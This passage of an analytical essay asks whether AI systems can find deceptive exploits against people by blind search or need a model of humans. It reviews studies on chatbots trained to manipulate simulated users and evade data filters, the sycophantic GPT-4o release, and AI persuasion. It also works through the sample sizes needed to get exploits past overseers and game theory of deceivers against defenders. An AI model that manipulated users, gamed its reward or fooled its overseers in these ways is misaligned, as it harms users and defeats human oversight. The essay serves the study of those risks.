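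The safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about successful bookings but steered users away from booking instead. Training had selected for an exploit that could get past the filter, and that exploit was harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model.

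When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot reason in private before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it also described manipulating users for their own benefit. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so we can't tell from it whether the chatbot represented its behavior as manipulation.

### When real users did the rating

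Both 2024 studies used models that are now old and small, and neither trained a model on live users' ratings. Evidence from such training later came from a commercial product, GPT-4o, which people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

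One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the changes were combined, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings as cleanly as an experiment would.

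OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable numbers and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the fault, and about five to remove it completely. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that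 it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This is partly reassuring for people who worry about fast exploits. OpenAI could withdraw the behaviour from everyone at once, so users did not each have to learn to resist it. But test users' approval had helped get the update released. OpenAI also had a motive to reverse it, whereas a scammer who ran the same kind of search would have no reason to stop when it worked. Flattery this heavy is also fairly easy to notice, and a slight slant in the chatbot's advice might have lasted much longer.

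### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Developers can also train a model to win over a simulated audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred from a pair. In the simpler of two training methods, the researchers kept the message that most of the audience chose and trained the model that wrote it to produce more like it.

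The gains were mostly modest. After training, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's about 56% of the time, but Qwen's won barely more than half the time. In the election and social media tasks, the trained models won between 52% and 58% of the time.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, such as false claims about a product or invented facts in a news post. Such content was more common in the trained model than in its original in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some of the relative increases were large, but from a low base. For example, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under one method. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the trained model's posts were more popular. El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different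 training methods.

The researchers tested only one result on real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to its success rate with the simulated audience. This suggests that persuasion learned by trial and error on simulated people can also work on real ones, at least for short sales pitches.

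In the second training method, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. When models trained by the two methods competed, the one that had learned to predict thoughts won only 50% to 52% of the time on average, depending on the task. Its advantage would be expected to be larger if understanding an audience were the main way to win it over. Keeping what worked, without predicting thoughts, achieved nearly as much. However, both methods relied on an audience that was already a simulation of people.

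### How much does it help to know the individual?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest relevant experiment, suggests that methods that work on nearly everyone matter more than studying each person's weaknesses, which is how many people fear AI will manipulate them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Most of the models had instructions to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

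The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. They told the model about the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, trained it on conversations that included personal details such as age and party, or used personal details to choose the most promising replies. On average, personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points to the effect, and no version added more than 1 point.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight ways of arguing, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. A general instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.29 points compared with simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists had recommended did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

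Learning from past conversations also helped, but how much depended on the method. When the researchers trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for open models and made a small one as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points.

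Here, predicting people's reactions clearly beat copying past successes, whereas El and Zou found little difference. This may be because a conversation can succeed when the participant is already ready to change their mind, and the model learns little from copying such a conversation. El and Zou's audience compared two messages directly, which gave a cleaner signal about the messages themselves.

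Adapting to people may still be useful despite the small effect of personalisation. Every chatbot in the experiment could respond to what the participant wrote, so the 0.43 points measure only what extra personal information added. That information was also mostly about politics and demographics, and the researchers did not look for people who were lonely, desperate or easily led. The simulated therapy users suggest another reason to tailor a message. Bad advice that delights 2% of people and alarms the rest works only if the rest never see it. Tailoring would help keep such an exploit hidden, even if it added little to the average effect.

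### Winning by sheer volume

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg and a partly different team compared AI using the earlier study's fact-based approach with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. AI changed their political opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 5.6 points more than the winners of an online persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In conversations about donating part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

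The researchers divided people into 49 groups by characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology. AI's advantage was statistically reliable in 45 of them, so it did not depend on a few susceptible groups. People who knew more about the issue were only slightly better protected.

After eight hours of coaching, the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI. In that time, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied which of their own conversations had worked, and saw what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was as persuasive as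 the coached debaters.

The slower AI also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims very closely predicted persuasive effect. The researchers can't say why. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. Or making more claims might raise the chance of including the one argument that this particular person finds convincing. If so, the AI would be doing something like blind search within a single conversation, and would not need to know in advance which argument would work.

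The AI's advantage over the best humans came from writing faster. This is different from a high adaptation rate, because the AI did not have to learn anything from one conversation to the next. When slowed down, it still matched some of the best debaters in the world, so volume was not its only strength.

Not all of this persuasion was manipulation. Fact-checking in the 2025 study rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and someone who changes their mind because of a true and relevant fact has not been manipulated. But the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false claims. The falsehoods themselves may not have helped, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims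 were about equally linked to persuasion. A search that rewards persuasion would therefore do little to filter out false claims.

### What if people had time to learn?

None of these experiments tests whether an exploit still works once people have had time to learn about it. In the studies with simulated users, those users stayed the same throughout training, so a trick that worked on them in the first round would still work in the last. These studies are useful for finding out what a search can discover, but they leave out how exploits would become less effective as real people learned about them.

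Both Hackenburg studies followed up with participants to measure how long the effect lasted, but neither tested whether the same people had become harder to persuade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 study, most of the effect on opinions had faded within months, and the effect on donations was undetectable when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

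Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people might learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, which would limit the effect. The evidence for this is weak so far, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow.

A direct test would have the same people use the same system many times and sometimes reveal that it had misled them, while the system kept training on their reactions. In the study by Jones and colleagues, four exposed errors removed most of an assistant's influence, but the assistant did not keep searching for ways to win back trust. The GPT-4o episode involved real users and a system trained on their ratings, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, too soon to find out whether people would have tired of the flattery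 on their own.

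## Can the search run faster than people answer without a model of people?

A computer can write thousands of versions of a message before anyone has finished reading the first. But a blind search needs people's reactions to determine which version works, so its speed depends on how many people it can reach and how long they take to respond. Each attempt also gives somebody a chance to recognise the trick. The experiments that trained chatbots on simulated users avoided both the wait for human responses and the risk of detection during training.

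### The price of one comparison

How many people does a search need before it can tell that one version works better than another? Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave statisticians in drug research a rule simple enough to memorise. Each version needs about

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

people, where p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them.

The 16 comes from two conventional standards, as Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains. The test should report a difference only 5% of the time when none exists, which requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, and it should find a real difference 80% of the time, which requires another 0.84. The true difference must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result, because both groups contribute random error, gives roughly 16.

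The table applies the rule to an exploit that now works on 5% of people. The third column is based on a million contacts a day. The last is based on 20 overseers (people who check an AI system's work) making a total of 200 judgements a day.

| Success rate of the new version | People needed per version | Versions tested per day on a million contacts | Time per version with 20 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
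| 6% | 8,316 | 120 | six weeks |
| 10% | 444 | 2,250 | two days |
| 50% | 16 | 63,000 | less than a tenth of a day |

These figures show the rough scale of the problem and are not a hard limit. If the search already knows the old version's success rate precisely, 8 replaces 16 and the search needs half as much evidence. It can also drop versions that start badly and make progress through many uncertain choices without settling each one. But d² stays in the denominator whatever the method, so blind search needs four times the evidence to detect an improvement half as large.

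Dramatic improvements are rare. Companies constantly run this kind of comparison, called an A/B test, on their websites. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) report in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's platform improved what they were meant to improve. At Google, only about 10% of tests led to changes in the business. Those ideas came from professionals who knew their users well, so random variants would presumably do worse.

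The successes also tend to be small. Kohavi (2022), in *Raise the Bar on Shared A/B Tests*, treats a 10% relative gain as about the most to expect from a typical test. That would raise our exploit's success rate only from 5% to 5.5%. He calculates that detecting such a gain under a stricter standard of evidence takes 45,600 users per version. With a million contacts a day, the search could then test about 22 versions daily.

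Some of the apparent winners will look better only by chance. If 12 of the 120 versions in the first row really are better, the search will find about ten of them, along with about three flukes. Still, Kohavi cites an estimate that several of the largest companies together ran over 100,000 test versions in 2018, or roughly 270 a day. A search with an audience that large could find many small improvements with no model of why they work, but a system that has to get past a few overseers could not.

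### People learn while the test runs

The calculation assumes that people stay the same throughout the test. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, between 8 and 25 of every 100 people who received a phishing email would have reported it. At that rate, 8,316 contacts would produce at least 660 reports of a single version, most of them long before the results showed whether that version was an improvement. Sixteen contacts would produce between one and four. Most people have no button for reporting a suspicious message, so a search among the general public would produce fewer reports, but testing small refinements would still expose the sender far more than testing large jumps.

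The problem is worse for the 20 overseers, because each would have judged more than 400 attempts by the end of the six weeks. If they find out which outputs misled them, they may become much harder to fool before the test ends, as participants did in the study by Jones and colleagues.

Repeated judgements by the same person also give less information about people in general than judgements by different people. Suppose the search is meant to estimate how people in general would react, and that two judgements by one person have a correlation of 0.05, which is quite low. If k people make m judgements each, their answers carry as much information as km/(1 + 0.05(m − 1)) independent judgements. The 8,316 judgements then count as about 380, and more judgements from the same 20 people could never raise that above 400. A system that needs to fool only these 20 has less trouble with the correlation,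 since it can compare versions on the same person, but more trouble with what that person learns along the way.

People also affect one another. Kohavi and Longbotham note that spillover between users of a social network breaks the usual assumption that one person's treatment has no effect on another's result. Someone who received one version can warn others, making the next version less likely to work on them. The search may then discard a good exploit because of a warning about an earlier one.

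The length of each test also limits the search's speed. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least a week, and longer when the first effect of a change may differ from its lasting effect. They point out that making a search engine worse forces people to enter more queries, which looks like success until they move to a competitor. Exploits that wear out quickly also look successful at first. Scoring each version on its first day will favour such exploits, but waiting to see which ones last gives up much of the search's speed.

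### Three ways to avoid the wait

The simplest way round the bottleneck is to test on more people at once. This needs no model of them and lets the search compare more versions in parallel, but it doesn't shorten the wait before the search can build on the results. If every test takes a week, the search gets 52 rounds of improvement a year, whether it contacts a million people or a billion.

The system could also learn from records of how people have already reacted, which it can do without waiting for answers or making anyone suspicious. But the records only cover what has already been tried. To choose among messages that nobody has sent, the system has to use the records to predict how people would respond, which means it has a model of people.

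The most powerful option is to practise on simulated people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They wanted to train an AI "adversary" to steer people's choices, but judged it unfeasible to train on people directly because people respond slowly and the training needs too many examples. So they first trained a small neural network, the "learner model", to predict people's next choices in a simple game. The adversary then practised against this network for hundreds of thousands of training steps before they tested it on people. The method of predicting choices came from an earlier study of 101 people with and without depression, *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019).

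In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could decide when. It learned to assign the target's rewards when people were likely to choose that square, and the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. The learner model, which simulated people, had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was only slightly less effective against real people.

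In another game, the participant could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. When the researchers trained the adversary to maximise its own earnings, it began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this strategy by trial and error, with every trial run on a model of people.

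The adversary worked better when it was trained against a model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary for the squares game against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. Against the learner model of humans, this adversary got the favoured square chosen 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the first. Its advantage over an even split was less than a third of the first adversary's.

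### Is a simulated person a model of the target?

If a search can replace real trials with trials on simulated people, it has a model of people, even though it may look blind. The simulated reactions have to resemble what people would do, and because the search mostly tries new things, the resemblance has to hold for things that no person has yet encountered. The model can be very crude. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, uses networks with only four internal units to stand in for people in this kind of game.

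The most disputable step is the claim that the model is *internal* to the system. Engineers could build the simulator, train the system with it, and then deploy the system without it. Dezfouli and colleagues did something close to this in a third game, in which people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose only when the rare symbols would appear, and it received no information about the participant's responses or the state of the learner model. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's schedule, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came in random order. A written list of those times would work equally well without containing a model of anybody.

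A deployed exploit can work without a model of people, even if finding it required one. Kumar and Garrabrant propose building AI systems without human models, but inspecting a finished system might reveal no such model although the system had learned its exploits by practising on one. A ban on human models would therefore have to cover training as well.

The learner model was trained only on people playing ordinary games, but the adversary pushed it into unusual situations where its predictions might be poor, a problem Dezfouli and colleagues call "extrapolation error". They suggest testing the result on people, retraining the model on their reactions and repeating the process, which brings back some of the waiting for people to respond. A simulator trained on trusting people might have the same problem with people who are becoming suspicious, because its data would include no examples of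 them.

### How good are the simulators now?

The learner models of 2020 each covered one game. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a single model for a wide range of psychological experiments. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The training took about five days on one high-end processor.

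In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. On average, its scores correspond to a probability of about 64% for the choice a person actually made, against 57% for the specialised models. It also did better than the competing models when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option to a game. In one test, it predicted human choices in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's choices with only 35% accuracy, so it had learned something specific to people.

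The untrained Llama's scores correspond to about 56%, almost level with the specialised models, even before any training on the experimental data. A system built on a language model has therefore already learned a good deal about human behaviour from human writing when it begins a search, even if its developers never ask it to predict anybody's reaction.

These results don't show that Centaur could rehearse a fraud. Its data come from laboratory tasks, where people press keys and choose among fixed options. Binz and colleagues kept logic questions out of its training, and on those it gave people's actual answers a probability of about 19%, compared with Llama's 15%. Questions with more possible answers are harder to predict, but a deceiver would want more accurate predictions than this. Predicting how someone's trust changes over months of contact is also a different problem from predicting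 answers in these tasks.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts many choices well but raises theoretical objections to treating it as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. A deceiver could ignore these objections as long as the predictions held, but a model that matches people's choices for the wrong reasons may fail just when people change their behaviour to resist.

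### Does a successful search end up with a model anyway?

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. Cuckoos whose eggs are accepted leave more offspring, so over many generations their eggs can come to resemble those of the host. Blind selection has then put information about the hosts into the egg, in the sense that a biologist could learn a lot about what hosts accept by looking at it.

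The information in the egg is a record of what worked, not a model of the host. If the hosts began to reject spotted eggs, nothing in the egg or the cuckoo would predict it, and the population would adapt only by losing eggs. Trained neural networks are less clear-cut, because they often apply what they learn to new cases. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated therapy users learned a rule about which users would welcome harmful advice. Several mathematical results bear on whether a system must acquire a model of this kind to succeed.

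In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a hunter responds to a flying pheasant. The event and the response together determine the outcome. They call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, measured by entropy. They prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same event. If a regulator gave different responses to the same event and the outcomes differed, favouring one response would make the outcomes less varied. If the outcomes were the same, the regulator could drop one response and become simpler. They call the resulting fixed mapping from events to responses a model.

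That is a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping could assign the same response to every event. A scam letter sent unchanged to everyone would then count as a model of its readers. Because the theorem defines good regulation by how consistent the outcomes are, a letter that every reader throws away would even count as perfect regulation. Conant and Ashby note that some regulators that are not models succeed equally well but are needlessly complicated.

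Richens and colleagues prove something much closer to what we need. By a *world model* they mean a prediction of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. In deception, this might be the chance that a certain message turns a doubtful person into a trusting one. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, including goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can observe what such an agent does when given different goals can work out each probability P to within

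√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so each choice gives some information about the probabilities. Enough choices determine them, whether or not anyone designed the agent to hold a model.

If an event has an even chance and an agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible performance, we can use the formula to estimate the event's probability to within 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 50 steps. With two steps, the margin is 0.75, which is too wide to be useful. Rare events are harder to estimate because the margin can exceed the probability itself. For a response that only 2% of people give, it is still 0.03 at 50 steps. A very capable agent could therefore have little information about the few people who fall for a scam.

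Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results needs no model. Such an agent can behave perfectly even though its choices carry no information about the probabilities. A single narrow exploit falls into this category because it has one goal, succeeds or fails as soon as the person reacts, and need not work for any other purpose. A con in which the agent builds trust for months, responds to doubts and changes its aim when the victim does is much closer to what the main theorem covers.

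The theorem also makes assumptions that don't hold for people. The agent must see the full state of its environment, but nobody can see another person's beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result without requiring full visibility. The probabilities must also stay the same over time, but they change when people learn from being deceived. One could treat a person's level of distrust as part of the state, but the agent can't see that directly either. The theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

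*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by two of the same researchers, deals with change more directly. It proves that an agent that keeps performing well across a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which is a model of what causes what. This theorem also doesn't apply to a fixed exploit, because a fixed exploit doesn't adapt. A system that kept deceiving people as they learned, changed channels and warned each other would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, provided it adjusted without a new round of failures each time.

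The theorems don't rule out a blind search that performs badly whenever people change, then recovers by trying new variants. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn a good enough model of its surroundings has to keep learning through interaction, and is limited by the speed of that interaction. A deceiver in that position has to wait for people to answer.

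## Does theory favour the faster side?

Waiting for answers slows a deceiver, but people also take time to adapt, so the deceiver may still be faster. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists use to study pairs such as hosts and parasites, can show how much that speed would help. In its models, variants appear at random and the more successful ones spread. Neither side predicts anything, so the models suit blind search.

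### A race with two options on each side

In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) analyse one of the simplest games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side chooses between two options. One side wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

Suppose that scammers can pose as a bank by text message or by phone, and that at any time people trust one of these channels and are careful with the other. The scammers win when they use the trusted channel. A cycle then goes as follows:

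1. Everyone trusts texts and the scammers send texts, so the scammers win.
2. A few people start to distrust texts and trust calls instead. They lose less money, others copy them, and the scammers start losing.
3. A few scammers try phoning. It works, other scammers copy them, and the scammers win again.
4. People go back to trusting texts, and the scammers lose until they go back to sending them.

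Neither side makes lasting progress, but the side that changes faster spends less of its time losing.

In the model, each side is a population of N members. One at a time, a member copies another, and winners are 1 + w times as likely as losers to be copied. Occasionally a member switches to the other option instead of copying faithfully. Veller and colleagues describe this process mainly as biological reproduction, but note that researchers also use it to model people imitating each other. If switches are rare, each new variant either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears.

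For two populations of equal size under equally strong selection, the ratio of the time that side 1 spends winning to the time it spends losing is

(1 + sr) / (r + s), where s = (1 + w)^(N − 1).

Here r is the number of new variants side 1 produces for each one side 2 produces, and s measures how reliably selection keeps improvements and drops mistakes. With N = 50 and w = 0.05, s is about 10.9. The table gives the share of time the scammers win if they are side 1 and w stays at 0.05.

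| Scammers' rate of new variants, relative to the public's | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 59% | 84% | 90% |
| 1,000 times | 61% | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Unlimited | 61% | 91.6% | 99.2% |

In the middle column, the scammers gain 34 percentage points from the first tenfold increase in speed but only 7.5 from the next hundredfold increase. They cannot exceed 91.6% at any speed.

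The limit comes from the scammers' own mistakes. With N = 50, a variant that does better than the rest takes over about 5.2% of the time, and one that does worse takes over by luck about 0.48% of the time. The ratio of the first figure to the second is s. While the scammers are losing, they can be rescued by an improvement of their own (at relative rate sr) or a mistake by the public (at rate 1). While they are winning, their lead can be ended by an improvement by the public (at rate s) or a mistake of their own (at rate r). Dividing the sum of the first two rates by the sum of the last two gives the formula. When r is very large, the public's changes hardly matter and the ratio approaches s, because the scammers' speed makes them both gain and lose winning positions more often.

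The limit therefore depends on how well the fast side tells good variants from bad ones, not on anything the defenders do. A blind search that adopts every apparent winner after a small test will adopt many flukes and gain little from extra speed. But a search that keeps using a proven exploit while it tries variants on a few people would face almost no limit, so the limit can't be relied on to protect people from a careful deceiver.

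Veller and colleagues also ran the model with variants that were not especially rare. The faster side still did better over 50,000 generations, whether its speed came from more variants, shorter generations, stronger selection or a larger population. Over 50 generations, however, producing new variants faster gave no advantage by itself, because in a short contest each side mostly selects among the variants it already has. That suggests a deceiver that already has a range of tactics could do well in the short run without inventing any, and that inventing quickly helps only if the contest lasts longer.

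### What if one side is so fast that the other seems to stand still?

Damore and Gore (2011), in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, studied a host whose microbes adapt to it much faster than it adapts to them. Each host interacts only with its own microbes. They found that the outcome is the same as if the host moved first and the microbes responded. Moving first is a handicap when interests are opposed, as in rock-paper-scissors against someone who waits to see your hand. A chatbot that adapted separately to each user would put users in much the same position as the hosts.

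A very large difference in speed can also change whether the contest continues. In *Separation of evolutionary timescales in coevolving species*, Buckingham and Ashby (2023) consider traits that vary by degree and assume that the fast species finishes adapting before the slow one next changes. In some of their cases, the two species settle into a stable balance when they would have cycled or escalated had their speeds been similar. In others, a large gap in speed produces cycles that similar speeds would not. The outcome depends largely on how far the fast side must adapt when the slow side changes slightly. If a deceiver can respond to slightly warier people by making its messages slightly more polite, the two sides may settle down. The contest is more likely to continue if a little more wariness makes a whole type of message useless, because the deceiver must then switch to something different.

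One reply to Damore and Gore is that moving first is harmful only if the other side can see or predict the move. Suppose people chose at random whether to trust texts or calls, with equal chances each time. Scammers would win half the time whichever channel they used. Knowing the rule and changing tactics faster would not help them. Game theorists call choosing at random in this way a *minimax* strategy, because it makes the player's worst possible result as good as it can be.

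This doesn't contradict the 91.6% result, because the populations in that calculation never settle on an even mixture. Members copy whoever is doing better and new variants are rare, so one option eventually takes over. The public loses because it is predictable and the scammers are fast enough to exploit that.

Real people would have several difficulties with mixing:

- The choice has to be random at every encounter. If half the public always trusted texts and the other half always trusted calls, a scammer who could not tell them apart would win half the time, but one who kept records on each person would soon win nearly always.
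- The right odds depend on what is at stake. If a phone scam takes $400 and a text scam takes $100, people who mix evenly lose $200 per attempt, because the scammers will always phone. People who trust calls only 20% of the time lose $80 per attempt on either channel.
- People's choices tend to follow their recent experience, which is how the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained could steer them.

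Mixing also protects people less when there are more ways to deceive them than they can watch. If people can guard only one of ten channels at a time, the best they can do is choose it at random, and scammers still win 90% of the time. A slow scammer with ten channels then does as well as a fast one, so the damage comes from the number of channels.

The two-by-two game leaves out another option, which is for people to distrust both channels and refuse even honest messages. Suppose that escaping deception is worth 1, being fooled is worth 0, and refusing everything loses them c. Refusing everything is then worth 1 − c, which is better than an even mixture if c is below 0.5. For people who don't mix, and whom a very fast scammer would fool 91.6% of the time, it is better even if c is as high as 0.91. A faster deceiver thus gives people reason to give up more honest communication. Once people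 refuse both channels, the deceiver gains nothing by switching between them, however quickly it switches. It would need a channel or disguise that people had not yet learned to refuse.

### Who has more to lose?

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out in 1979 that a rabbit chased by a fox runs for its life, while the fox runs only for a meal, so selection acts more strongly on rabbits. This *life-dinner principle* holds in the game that Veller and colleagues analyse, where the side with more at stake does better.

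The same equations show that a large enough advantage in speed can make up for lower stakes. Suppose that each side has 50 members, and that winning matters ten times as much to the public (w = 0.5) as to the scammers (w = 0.05). At equal speed, the public wins about 87% of the time. The scammers have to produce variants about seven times as fast as the public to win as often. At unlimited speed, they are back to winning 91.6% of the time.

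Fraud victims are often in the rabbit's position, because someone who could lose their savings has much more at stake in a single message than a scammer with thousands of other targets. Small manipulations can reverse the positions. If a chatbot flatters someone into staying five minutes longer, that person loses very little and may never think about it again. But if developers train the chatbot on how long people stay, those five minutes help shape how it behaves with everyone. Selection on the chatbot can then be strong even though no single user has much reason to resist.

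### When being slow pays

The results so far assume that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Veller and colleagues also analyse a game in which both sides gain from working together but prefer different terms. Take a company that wants users to accept long, chatty sessions and users who want short answers. Either side can insist on its own terms or give way:

- If one insists and the other gives way, the one that insists gets 2 and the other gets 1.
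- If both insist, they fail to agree and get nothing.
- If both give way, each gets k, which can be anything from 0 up to 2.

A side that adapts slowly may get the terms it wants because it is slow to give way. Bergstrom and Lachmann named this advantage the *Red King effect* in 2003, by contrast with the Red Queen. In their model, the slower population can be more likely to get the arrangement it prefers.

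Veller and colleagues find that the answer depends heavily on the kind of slowness. In the long run, when k is small, the side under slightly weaker selection does better. To move away from the other side's preferred terms, a side has to start insisting, and it does worse until the other side gives way. A side that responds weakly to losses starts insisting more often by chance, and the side that responds strongly tends to give way. When k is large, the terms usually change by both sides first giving in. The side that responds weakly then more often gives up terms that suited it, so responding strongly is better.

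The rate of new variants, by contrast, makes no difference in the long run if variants are rare and the two sides are otherwise alike. A side that tries more things reaches agreements more often but also breaks them more often, and the two effects cancel exactly. With 100 members on each side, raising w from 0.15 to 0.16 on one side changed the ratio of time spent on the two sets of terms by about a third. Changing the relative rate of variants across ten orders of magnitude changed that ratio less. A computer's main advantage over people, its ability to try many things, is therefore worth very little in this game.

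Over shorter periods, selection has the opposite effect. The side under stronger selection at first has the advantage when k is small and the disadvantage when k is large. If both populations are large and selection is strong, they may keep their first agreement for so long that the long-run result never matters.

Other models also show that when interests partly coincide, knowing which side is faster isn't enough to predict which will do better. In *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) find that evolving faster can be an advantage when many individuals interact at once, even in games where evolving slower is an advantage when only two interact. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, one species evolves eight times as fast as the other. The fast species gets the larger share of the benefits when there are no extra rewards for cooperating,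 but the slow species gets it once those rewards are large enough.

### Which game are people and AI systems in?

A scammer and a victim are in the opposed game, or close to it. A company that sells a chatbot is not in that game with its users, because both gain if the chatbot gives good answers, though they disagree about things like flattery or how much time people should spend with it. A product that users come to dislike is also bad for the company, which is why OpenAI had a motive to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update. An AI system trying to get a bad plan past its overseers could be in both games at once, because it would depend on them to keep it running while its interest in that plan was opposed to theirs.

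The AI system is also not necessarily the faster side. People can lose trust in a bad assistant after a few conversations. A chatbot can adjust its replies within a conversation, but if its developers update it only every few months, it adapts more slowly to its users as a group. Between updates, users may adapt to it instead. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) shows how adapting faster can be a disadvantage. In a repeated game of cooperation, an extortionate player makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate but takes the larger share of the gains. When the players come from two separate populations, such strategies can emerge in the one that evolves more slowly. A service that never improves its terms could gain in a similar way if people find it useful enough to keep and adjust to it.

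The game can also change while the two sides are playing it. In *From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025), a host interacts with a partner that may help or harm it, such as a plant with soil bacteria that may or may not supply it with nitrogen. The partner always gains from the interaction, but helping costs it something. The host can evolve an ability to discriminate, so that it interacts more with helpful partners than with harmful ones. The frequency of interaction is

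f = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

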